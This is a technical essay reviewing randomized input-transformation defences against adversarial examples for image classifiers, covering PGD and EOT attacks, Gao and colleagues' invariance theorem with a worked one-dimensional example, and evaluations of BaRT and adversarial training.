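# Randomness and invariance in defences against adversarial examples

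## Two ways randomness could protect a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. In a typical case from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a king penguin makes a standard network label it a chihuahua.

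The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. A common budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other budgets cap the overall size of the change or confine it to one small patch of the image.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs the model gets right, and accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs it still gets right after the attack. Conditional robust accuracy is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. This ratio can be higher for a model that is worse on both measures. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 clean images right and 40 under attack has a conditional robust accuracy of 50%, while one that gets 50 right and 35 under attack has 70%.

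A randomized defence makes a random choice each time the model runs. It may resize the image by a random amount, add noise, or pick one of several models to answer. Each outcome of that choice is called a draw, written θ. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that random changes to the input protect a model only while they also cause it to make errors, and that the protection fades as the model learns to ignore the changes. They asked for new uses of randomness that would separate the protection from the errors.

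### Attackers, PGD and adversarial training

How much a random draw can hide depends on what the attacker already knows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the usual definition of a white-box attacker, who has the model's architecture and weights and a full description of the defence, and knows the distribution of the draws but not the next draw. A query attacker sees only the model's outputs for inputs of their choice. Gao and colleagues grant that random transformations hinder an attacker who can make only a few queries, but criticise their use against white-box attackers.

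The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label y. The gradient tells the attacker, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss. Every step moves each pixel value by a fixed amount α in that direction and then pulls back any value that has left the budget:

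$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{i} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{i}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xⁱ is the image after i steps, f gives the model's score for every label, sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, and Π pulls the image back into the budget. With steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value reaches its limit after eight steps in one direction. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do no better.

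The same paper built a defence out of the attack. Adversarial training looks for weights w that do well on the worst input within the budget:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and fits the model to the attacked image with its correct label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. That figure held up when Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. They broke six completely and one partly, but still listed adversarial training at 47%. Adversarial training needs no random draw when the model runs, so a randomized defence is worth having only if it beats adversarial training or adds to it.

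### The hope that the attacker cannot predict the draw

A randomized defence makes PGD harder because the attacker computes a gradient for one random draw and the model then classifies the image using another. Xie and colleagues built their defence on this by resizing each image to a random size and padding it with zeros at random positions. Their set-up gives 12,528 possible patterns per image, and they reasoned that an attacker could not practically optimise against all of them. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) makes a similar argument, that fooling a model across a distribution of transformed images is harder than fooling it on one image. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) still describes randomization as a way to make attackers' gradients unreliable, though it also lists the known way around this.

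That way around is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker takes m random draws at every step, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{i} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_{\theta_j}(x^{i})), y\big)\Big)\Big)$$

The symbol t_θ(x) stands for the input after the defence has transformed it with draw θ. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so averaging the gradients over a sample of draws estimates the direction that raises the loss for the defence as a whole. An attack of k steps with m draws each needs k × m gradients, so ten steps with five draws need as many as fifty steps of plain PGD. With 30 draws per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the defence with 12,528 patterns to 0%. Gao and colleagues later found that explicit averaging was unnecessary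 against several such defences, because PGD meets a new draw at every step and so averages implicitly.

So the attacker never needed to predict the draw. *Stochastic Security* (2020) explains that averaging a randomized classifier's scores over all draws gives a fixed classifier, and that a fair evaluation must attack this fixed classifier using enough draws to approximate it. An evaluation with too few draws measures gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attack but adversarial examples still exist.

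*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) splits measured robustness along this line. It counts as bona fide only the part that persists when attacker and defender share the same fixed draw. It attributes the rest to the difficulty of attacking through randomness and calls it gradient masking. That label seems too quick, because the rest can have two causes. Some attacks average over too few draws, which more computation will fix. In other cases, no single change within the budget fools most draws, and more computation won't help. Unpredictability gives a defender lasting protection only in cases of the second kind, which depend on how differently the model behaves from one draw to the next. Simply adding draws doesn't produce them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from one of its case studies that defences without a principled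 reason for their randomness rarely gain from it.

### The hope that ignoring random changes carries over

Randomness could also help during training. A model that learns to correctly classify thousands of randomly altered copies of an image may also correctly classify a copy that an attacker has altered on purpose.

The best case for this comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are the same phenomenon. For a linear model the connection is exact. If the model errs on a share μ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its nearest error lies at distance

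$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image at that noise level lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times further. The neural networks they tested came close to the linear prediction, so reducing errors in noise should push adversarial examples further out.

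Training on noisy images increased the average distance to the nearest error that Ford and colleagues could find, but adversarial training increased it more. The formula suggests why training on noise increases this distance slowly. To double the distance from 0.23 at the same noise level, a linear model would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million.

The kind of random change also matters. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injects noise modelled on how a network's internal activations vary together when its input images change. Noise modelled on the response to images with added Gaussian noise gave about as much robustness as noise modelled on the response to adversarial images. Noise modelled on more natural image changes helped less.

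Some invariances make models less robust. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, study a task with just two images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. A model free to use the dot's position can place its boundary halfway between the images, at distance 1 from each. If a linear model must give the same answer wherever the dot sits, it can separate the classes only by the image's total brightness, which an attacker can alter by changing every pixel a tiny amount. The distance to an error then falls to 1/√d for an image of d pixels, or about 0.03 for 32 by 32 pixels. On two standard sets of small greyscale images, Singla and colleagues also found that shift-invariant networks were less robust than fully connected ones, and that a network became more robust when they reduced its shift invariance.

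Training a model for both invariances doesn't remove the conflict either. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) combined small rotations and translations of handwritten digits with adversarial changes to the pixels, and found that learning to ignore both became harder as the budget grew.

When the benefit of random training carries over to the finished model, it is in the trained weights, so the defender doesn't need to keep making random draws after training. *Faults That Fortify* describes a method of this type, which gets its randomness from errors in an undervolted graphics processor during training and produces a model that runs deterministically.

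### Invariance to the defence

The two kinds of protection require opposite behaviour from the model. If randomness hinders the attacker by making the outcome depend on the draw, the model's answer on an attacked image has to change with the draw. But a model that has learned to ignore the random changes gives the same answer every time.

Gao and colleagues make this precise. Let F(x) be the label the model gives to input x. The model is invariant to the defence if

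$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every draw } \theta \text{ and every input } x.$$

Since the equation holds for every input, it holds for any adversarial example x′ that fools the undefended model. So F(t_θ(x′)) = F(x′), and the defended model gives the same wrong label for every draw of θ. The defended model also correctly classifies any attacked image that the undefended model gets right. Accuracy under attack is therefore identical with and without the defence. The attacker doesn't need EOT and can instead run PGD on the undefended model and use the result.

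The argument holds only if the model is invariant on every input, including attacked ones. Defenders usually pursue invariance by fine-tuning the model on transformed training images with their correct labels, and many add a majority vote over repeated draws. Because this fine-tuning uses clean images, it does not by itself guarantee invariance on attacked ones. Whether real defences are invariant on clean images but not on attacked ones is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues prove for a one-dimensional classifier that the gain from randomness vanishes as the model regains invariance, and their experiments with image transformations suggest the same.

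They conclude that random transformations add no inherent robustness. The transformations shift inputs away from what the model has learned, causing errors that look like protection. They note that adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but without deliberately introducing errors.

### Separating the protection from the errors

They want future defences to decouple robustness from invariance, and they name two ways this could work. The protection could come from something other than variance across random draws, or the variance could affect only adversarial inputs.

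A defence without useful variance would have to get its protection elsewhere, for instance from a model that adversarial training has already made robust. By the argument above, if the model is fully invariant, the random draws contribute nothing to accuracy under attack, though they may still serve another purpose. Gao and colleagues exempt randomized smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an input to produce a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction.

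Variance confined to adversarial inputs is easier to see with one image and three draws. The labels below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Input | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant on every input | clean penguin | penguin | penguin | penguin |
| | attacked penguin | chihuahua | chihuahua | chihuahua |
| Varies on every input | clean penguin | penguin | seal | penguin |
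| | attacked penguin | penguin | seal | chihuahua |
| Varies only on attacked inputs | clean penguin | penguin | penguin | penguin |
| | attacked penguin | chihuahua | penguin | penguin |

The last model loses no accuracy on the clean image, and the attack fools it on one draw in three. This counts as protection only if a white-box attacker who averages over all three draws can do no better. If another change within the budget fooled every draw, EOT would search for that change. The draws must therefore have weaknesses that do not overlap. In other words, transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, must be low between them.

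The example also shows that the benefit may not come from the random choice. A defender who ran all three draws and took a majority vote would classify the attacked penguin correctly every time, without randomness. Picking one draw at random does better only when the attack fools two of the three, because the vote then fails while a single draw is still right a third of the time.

Gao and colleagues suggest looking for such draws by dividing the task into subproblems, each of which the model can solve well alone. An attacker would then have to beat all of them, with less of the budget available for each. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* sorts the options by where the randomness acts. Randomness "below" the input selects among its components, such as different modalities (for example, a camera and another sensor) or independent patches of an image.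 Randomness "beyond" the input routes the whole input to one of several models that do not share adversarial examples. The paper adds that keyword spotting in speech divides naturally by frequency.

These are directions for research, and the paper tests none of them. For the patch route, the paper cites Levine and Feizi's certified defence against patch attacks, while Gao, Shumailov and colleagues' blog post about the same work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, cites a method based on random cropping. The appendix says that the study cannot support conclusions about randomized defences that leave the input untransformed, although its authors expect the findings to extend to them. Routing among models is one such defence, so neither the theorem nor the main experiments show whether it would work.

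The same list of advice includes a warning that randomness alone does not provide robustness, and that a defence must combine it with something inherently robust. In the penguin example, choosing a draw at random does not make the three draws fail on different images. That difference would have to come from the models' training or the structure of the data.

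## A one-dimensional classifier where the gain disappears

The argument from full invariance does not cover models that are only partly invariant. Gao and colleagues work out this case on a task simple enough to solve exactly.

Each input is a single number x, and its label y is −1 or +1, equally often. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the label:

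$$x \mid y \sim N(y, 1)$$

The attacker may move x by up to ε in either direction. The defence adds a random number θ drawn from N(1, σ²), so t_θ(x) = x + θ. The mean is 1 rather than 0 because common image defences shift inputs away from what the model has learned as well as randomizing them. We start with σ = 1 and ε = 1.

### From undefended to defended and back

The undefended classifier is F(x) = sgn(x), which outputs +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Its clean accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the normal distribution function as before. The attacker subtracts 1 from every input labelled +1 and adds 1 to every input labelled −1. An input labelled +1 is then classified correctly only if it was originally above 1, which is true of half of them. Accuracy under attack is therefore 50%, and conditional robust accuracy is 50/84.1 = 59.4%.

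Now the defender switches on the random addition and leaves the classifier alone. The classifier receives x + θ, which has variance 2 and is centred on 0 for one class and 2 for the other. Its threshold is still at 0, in the middle of the class labelled −1, so it gets half of that class wrong. Clean accuracy falls to 71.1%. Writing Φ₂(z) = Φ(z/√2) for the distribution function at variance 2, conditional robust accuracy is

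$$\frac{\Phi_2(-\epsilon) + \Phi_2(2-\epsilon)}{\Phi_2(0) + \Phi_2(2)} = 70.4\%$$

By this measure the defence has gained eleven points. (In their appendix, Gao and colleagues print 67.7% for this stage in one place and 70.4% in another. The formula gives 70.4%.)

To recover the lost accuracy, the defender retrains the classifier on transformed inputs. The best threshold is now 1, halfway between the two new centres, so the classifier becomes sgn(x + θ − 1). Clean accuracy rises to 76.0% and conditional robust accuracy drops to 65.8%.

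The last step is a majority vote over many draws of θ. For a given x, x + θ − 1 is centred on x, so it has the same sign as x more often than not. With enough votes the outcome is always sgn(x), the classifier the defender started with.

| Stage | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Conditional robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | sgn(x) | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |
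| Defended | sgn(x + θ) | 71.1% | 50% | 70.4% |
| Retrained | sgn(x + θ − 1) | 76.0% | 50% | 65.8% |
| Majority vote | sgn(x) | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |

### Theorem 1 and why it holds

The theorem covers the ground between these stages by letting the threshold sit at any value k, so that the defended classifier is F_θ(x) = sgn(x + θ − k). Gao and colleagues measure its invariance by how often it agrees with the undefended classifier:

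$$R(k) = \Pr[F_\theta(x) = F(x)]$$

By own calculation, this rate is about 75% for the defended classifier, 82% after retraining and 100% after the vote.

Theorem 1 states that as the defender raises R(k) to preserve accuracy, the robustness from the defence strictly decreases. "Robustness" here means conditional robust accuracy. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The defender does nothing except add θ to the input.
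- Retraining does nothing except move the threshold k.
- The majority vote comes after retraining and uses a sufficiently large number of draws.
- σ = 1 and ε = 1, a choice the paper makes "without loss of generality".

The proof shows that the rate of invariance rises as k increases from 0 towards 1. Clean accuracy, Acc(k) = ½[Φ₂(k) + Φ₂(2 − k)], also rises, because its slope has the same sign as e − eᵏ. Conditional robust accuracy falls, because its slope has the opposite sign. Voting continues all three trends, because averaging over many draws acts like shrinking the noise.

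There is a shorter way to see the last two trends. Accuracy under attack at threshold k is ½[Φ₂(k − ε) + Φ₂(2 − k − ε)]. When ε = 1, the two arguments are k − 1 and 1 − k. They are equal and opposite, so the two terms add up to 1 whatever k is, and accuracy under attack is always one half. That leaves

$$\mathrm{Rob}(k) = \frac{1}{2\,\mathrm{Acc}(k)}$$

So the fall in robustness and the rise in clean accuracy are one fact written twice. Only the denominator moves.

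### The same defence at other budgets

The constant 50% comes from the choice of budget. With ε = 1, the attacker can move every +1 input down by 1 and every −1 input up by 1. Both classes then follow the same distribution, N(0, 1), so no classifier can tell them apart. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves the general rule for two equally common classes on a line. The attacker can hold every classifier to 50% exactly when 2ε is at least the largest gap between matching quantiles of the two classes. Here that gap is 2 at every quantile, so the attacker can do this whenever ε ≥ 1.

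Gao and colleagues' formulas can also be evaluated at other budgets. The following figures are own calculations, with σ still at 1.

| Stage | Under attack, ε = 0.5 | Conditional, ε = 0.5 | Under attack, ε = 1.5 | Conditional, ε = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 69.1% | 82.2% | 30.9% | 36.7% |
| Defended | 60.9% | 85.7% | 39.1% | 55.1% |
| Retrained | 63.8% | 83.9% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
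| Majority vote | 69.1% | 82.2% | 30.9% | 36.7% |

At ε = 0.5, the defence raises conditional robust accuracy from 82.2% to 85.7% but lowers the number of attacked inputs classified correctly from 691 to 609 out of 1,000. The conditional measure counts only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. It rises because the defence causes so many errors on clean inputs that this group shrinks proportionally more than the number of correct answers under attack. Retraining and voting then lower the conditional measure but raise the number of attacked inputs classified correctly. Judged by correct answers under attack, the trade-off in Theorem 1 is therefore reversed at this budget, because more invariance helps.

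At ε = 1.5 the result reverses. The defended classifier gets 39.1% right under attack, compared with 30.9% for the undefended one, and this time the gain is real on both measures. But under attack the defended classifier is right on 63.8% of the inputs labelled +1 and only 14.4% of those labelled −1. It does better overall because the push biases it towards answering +1, and an attacker strong enough to move most inputs across a central threshold succeeds less often against a classifier strongly biased towards one answer.

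The extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1. It gets 50% right under any attack, which beats every stage in the table at ε = 1.5, and its conditional robust accuracy is 100%. Pydi and Jog show that for two such normal distributions, a constant answer is optimal once the budget reaches half the distance between the centres. For smaller budgets, they show that the plain threshold halfway between the centres is the most robust classifier.

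The reversal makes sense once the random addition is rewritten. Adding θ to the input and comparing with 0 is the same as leaving the input alone and comparing it with −θ, so the defence amounts to a random threshold. A fixed threshold at c has accuracy under attack

$$A(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(1 + c - \epsilon) + \Phi(1 - c - \epsilon)\big]$$

When ε is below 1, moving the threshold away from the middle (c = 0) lowers the accuracy under attack, A(c). When ε = 1, A(c) is flat, and when ε is above 1, any move away from the middle raises it. The randomized defence's accuracy under attack is the average of A(c) over the thresholds it draws.

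The choice of measure also affects how to read experiments on images. For attacks that aim at any wrong label, Gao and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. This rate is 100% minus conditional robust accuracy, so a low rate can reflect poor clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail.

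### How much of the gain comes from randomness

If the defence adds exactly 1 to every input, with no noise, the classifier becomes sgn(x + 1). Its clean accuracy is 73.9% and its conditional robust accuracy at ε = 1 is 67.7%. This may be the source of the 67.7% in the appendix, a figure the paper does not explain.

Of the eleven points gained at the second stage, the fixed push accounts for about eight and the noise for fewer than three. Even the gain from the noise doesn't require randomness, since a fixed threshold at −1.16 matches the randomized defence in both clean accuracy (71.1%) and conditional robust accuracy (70.4%).

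R(k) therefore measures agreement with the undefended classifier, not how much the answer varies between draws. The classifier sgn(x + 1) never varies, but it disagrees with the undefended classifier on every input between −1 and 0, so it counts as less than fully invariant. Most of the "lack of invariance" in the toy model comes from a misplaced threshold. A transformation can also violate the previous section's definition of invariance, F(t_θ(x)) = F(x), without being random.

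With only two classes, a defender can always replace a randomized classifier with a deterministic one that has lower adversarial risk, which is the error rate under the strongest attack within the budget. Gnecco-Heredia, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Randomization for adversarial robustness*. The published version, *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023), describes where to find such classifiers for several kinds of randomness, including noise added to the input. In the toy model, a deterministic classifier can replace the randomized one because the defence scores the average of A(c) over its draws, and an average cannot exceed the best value in it. At ε = 0.5 the best value is at c = 0, the undefended classifier.

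### Nothing to guess and nothing to learn

That averaging step works because the attacker's best move is the same for every draw of θ. If the input is labelled +1, the attacker pushes it down as far as the budget allows. An attacker who knew the next draw in advance would do the same, so hiding the draw does not weaken the attack.

More generally, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* traces the part of measured robustness that comes from unpredictability to the cosine similarity between the changes computed for different draws. Two changes that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. In the toy model every pair of draws has a similarity of 1, so that part is zero even before the defender retrains anything. A defence that picks one of several models at random can still benefit from unpredictability, because a change that fools one model may not fool another.

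Second, the toy model omits one way that training on noise could make a network more robust. A neural network trained on noisy images can come to rely on different patterns in the image, some of which may be harder to attack. The toy classifier has one input feature and one adjustable number, so retraining can only move its threshold.

Retraining also cannot find a better classifier, because sgn(x) is already the most robust one possible for budgets below 1, and no classifier can exceed its 50% at ε = 1. A defence in this setting can therefore at best match the undefended model's robustness. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) offers some evidence that extra dimensions alone would not change this, since it proves that linear classifiers are optimal under attack for a two-class Gaussian task. Image classifiers are far from such a limit, as the gains from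 adversarial training show, so they are less certain to return to the undefended model's robustness.

In this model, variance also cannot be confined to adversarial inputs, which is one of the two routes that its authors recommend. Inputs are points on a line, so an input that the attacker has moved to 0.2 is identical to a clean input that was always at 0.2, and any classifier whose answer varies on the first also varies on the second. Adversarial images may differ from clean ones in ways that a model can detect, which would leave more room for this kind of defence, but that has to be tested by experiment.

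### What carries over to other uses of randomness

Theorem 1 proves that a random transformation can raise conditional robust accuracy purely by adding errors, and that restoring clean accuracy then removes the increase. This one example makes conditional robust accuracy unsafe as the only evidence for a defence, but it does not show that every random transformation behaves this way. Gao and colleagues support the wider claim with experiments on images.

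We can conclude very little from the theorem about defences that randomise over sub-models, sensors or image patches, because all three depend on different draws having different weaknesses, which the theorem's setting excludes.

Restricting the task to two classes matters too. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, by Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, constructs data distributions with more than two classes for which the best randomized classifier has significantly lower error under attack than the best deterministic one. No two-class model could have revealed these cases. The paper also identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomization to help.

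## Random image transformations

A defence for images can vary far more than the single number in the toy model. Early defences varied an image's position or size, and later ones chained many transformations together.

### From random crops to a set of 25 transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* tested three defences that use randomness:

- **Cropping** takes 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges each to full size and averages the model's predictions. Each square covers about a sixth of the image, so the network sees a different part of the attacker's pattern each time, always enlarged by the same factor.
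- **Total variation minimisation** drops a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images, choosing at random among the ten closest matches for each patch. The finished picture then contains no pixel that the attacker touched.

The paper predicted that the last two would withstand attacks because they are random and have no usable gradient. Cropping did best at first. With it, the network classified 40–60% of attacked images correctly, against a maximum of 76%. However, these attackers knew the network but not the defence.

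That gap in the attackers' knowledge also made invariance look helpful. The network had already been trained on random crops, which the paper gives as a partial explanation for why cropping worked best. Retraining it on the other transformations greatly improved those defences against attacks computed on the original network. An attacker who ignores the transformation produces a pattern that the transformation may disrupt, and a retrained model classifies the transformed image more accurately. These results don't measure how well the defences work against an attacker who includes the transformation when searching for a pattern.

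Xie and colleagues resized and padded the image instead, which required no retraining. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the method came second in a contest for defences. Their entry combined it with an adversarially trained model, so the ranking doesn't show how much the randomness contributed.

Xie and colleagues also ran a small test with only four possible draws, padding a 330-pixel image to 331 pixels in each of the four possible positions. Adversarial examples that an iterative attack had computed for one position often failed in the others. They concluded that even this small amount of variation mitigates attacks. But the test only measures whether an attack on one draw works on another, whereas an attacker using EOT would look for one change that works on all four.

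Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, went much further. Their defence, BaRT, draws on 25 transformations, including blurs, added noise, colour changes and compression. For each prediction, it applies a random selection of them in random order and with random settings. Ten transformations can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, before counting the settings. Each transformation is a weak defence alone, but they hoped that no single change to an image could fool the model under most of the combinations.

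A summary on NVIDIA's developer site reports 57.1% top-5 accuracy under attack, 24 times better than earlier defences. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses.

### Breaking the earlier defences without EOT

Athalye and colleagues had broken random cropping and random resizing with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the gradient over 30 random draws at each step. Gao and colleagues reran these attacks and three others with a single draw per step, otherwise changing only the number of steps and the step size.

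| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

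The last three defences don't randomly transform the input before classifying it. Activation pruning switches off randomly chosen neurons inside the network. Discontinuous activation keeps only the largest outputs of a layer and isn't random, but the original attack on it averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image to find a usable direction. Statistical detection adds noise to an image and flags the image if the model's answer changes too little.

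Gao and colleagues also tested a defence that rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Attacks with fifty steps and one random rotation per step, and with ten steps and five rotations per step, both succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 99.0% when the attacker had to produce a particular one.

Plain PGD works here because its steps add up. If the steps are small, the image barely changes over m of them, so the attack evaluates m different draws at almost the same point. Ignoring the limit set by the budget, the total movement is roughly

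$$x^{i+m} - x^{i} \approx \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(t_{\theta_j}(x^{i})), y)\big)$$

EOT averages the gradients over random draws and then takes the sign, while plain PGD takes the sign of each gradient and adds up the signs over successive steps. The two usually push a pixel in the same direction if its gradient has the same sign in most draws.

Suppose 70% of draws favour raising a pixel's value and 30% favour lowering it. After 20 steps of size 1, the pixel has risen by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. With 200 steps of size 0.1, the average rise is still 8, but the standard deviation falls to 1.3. Smaller steps therefore make the attack more reliable without any explicit averaging. This fits a pattern in Gao and colleagues' appendix, where plain PGD did better with small steps and EOT with large ones.

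When the draws split almost evenly, the accumulated movement is small compared with the noise, and plain PGD needs many more steps. Gao and colleagues found that EOT helped against heavy Gaussian noise, but the older defences didn't vary the gradient enough to split the draws this evenly. A researcher who saw only the EOT attacks could easily have concluded that randomness made the attacker's work 30 times greater.

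### BaRT before and after fine-tuning

BaRT offered more randomness, so Gao and colleagues used it to test their claim that protection fades as the model learns to ignore the transformations. They used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet, and a ResNet-34, a standard image network that had 96.9% accuracy on clean images without the defence.

The defence applied up to six transformations: added noise, two kinds of blur, a swirl, a reduction in the number of pixel levels and the removal of random frequencies. For each prediction, it took a majority vote over 500 draws. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and targeted the model both before and after it was fine-tuned on transformed images.

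Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When almost every attack succeeds, accuracy under attack is close to zero regardless of clean accuracy, so the choice of measure doesn't matter here.

Gao and colleagues checked the model at intervals during fine-tuning and found that robustness had already dropped significantly before the model recovered most of its clean accuracy. At least in this experiment, the defender could not keep both by stopping fine-tuning early, although Singla and colleagues' work had suggested that a defender might gain robustness by removing only the invariance that clean accuracy doesn't need.

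However, the experiment used a weak attack, 200 steps of AutoPGD (a version of PGD that chooses its own step size) without EOT. Gao and colleagues chose this attack because EOT would have required more compute, plain PGD had worked in their earlier tests, and they wanted to compare models under the same attack.

The weakness of the attack hardly matters for the fine-tuned model, because the attack almost always succeeded anyway. For the model before fine-tuning, a failed attack could mean that no adversarial example existed or that noisy gradients prevented the attack from finding one. Gao and colleagues observe, in their work with Gaussian noise, that fine-tuning smooths the gradient. Some of the robustness that fine-tuning seemed to remove may therefore never have existed, and fine-tuning may only have made the adversarial examples easier to find. Rerunning the attack on the original model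 with many more steps and draws would help to separate the two explanations.

The subset also limits the result because the original BaRT chooses at random which transformations to apply, while Gao and colleagues always applied the same ones for a given number of transformations and randomised only their order and settings. Their experiment therefore can't show how well the full set of 25 works. They add that more transformations don't always make a stronger defence, since some, such as reducing the number of pixel levels, can weaken the effect of the others.

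### Better gradients against BaRT

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked a much fuller version of BaRT. They couldn't get the original code or weights, so they rebuilt it with 26 transformations, counting some kinds of noise separately, and applied ten per draw. Their perturbation budget on ImageNette was 16/255, twice that of Gao and colleagues.

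Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient. Raff and colleagues tested their defence by training a small network to imitate each transformation and using that network's gradient instead. Sitawarin and colleagues found that this works badly. For instance, the network computes each output pixel from inputs fewer than 11 pixels away, so it can't reproduce a crop that moves pixels across a 224-pixel image.

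The rebuilt defence had 88.1% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack depended heavily on how the attacker handled the gradients:

- With imitators, it was 52.3%.
- When the attacker computed gradients as if the transformations did nothing, it was 36.5%.
- With exact gradients where they existed and imitators elsewhere, it was 25.2%.

More than half of the apparent robustness in the first test therefore came from poor gradients. The true robustness may be lower than the remaining 25.2%, since these attacks took only 40 steps.

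Sitawarin and colleagues then asked whether BaRT had failed only because its designers chose the wrong transformations. They built their own defence from 33 types of transformation, replaced operations that had no gradient with smooth versions, and used an automated search to tune the settings for robustness. The defence had 89.0% accuracy on clean ImageNette images. The standard EOT attack reduced this only to 70.8%, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

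Their attack makes three changes. It averages the model's scores over random draws before computing the loss, which is the gap between the highest score for a wrong label and the score for the right one. It reduces the part of the gradient that passes through certain layers, a technique that helps adversarial examples transfer between networks. It also uses momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones.

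Momentum was especially important, since adding it alone to the standard attack reduced accuracy to 23%. Raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 20 in a 200-step version of the standard attack did not strengthen it (accuracy was 74.8% with 5 draws and 76.1% with 20). These results support the idea that an attacker can average over draws by accumulating steps. They also limit Gao and colleagues' finding that standard attacks are good enough, because a routine EOT evaluation of a defence with this much randomness can be wrong by more than 60 percentage points.

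Sitawarin and colleagues also compared their defence with adversarial training and a related method, TRADES, neither of which needs random draws. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on ImageNette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, under attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
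| Adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

The CIFAR-10 result is some evidence against the claim that random transformations add no robustness once the model has trained on them. The defended model classified 29.9% of attacked images correctly, while the undefended one classified none correctly. A stronger attack might lower that figure, and the defence also reduced clean accuracy by 14 points. Even if the 29.9% is accurate, adversarial training did much better at about the same clean accuracy. On ImageNette, TRADES had clean accuracy less than two points below that of the random defence and classified more than five times as many attacked images correctly.

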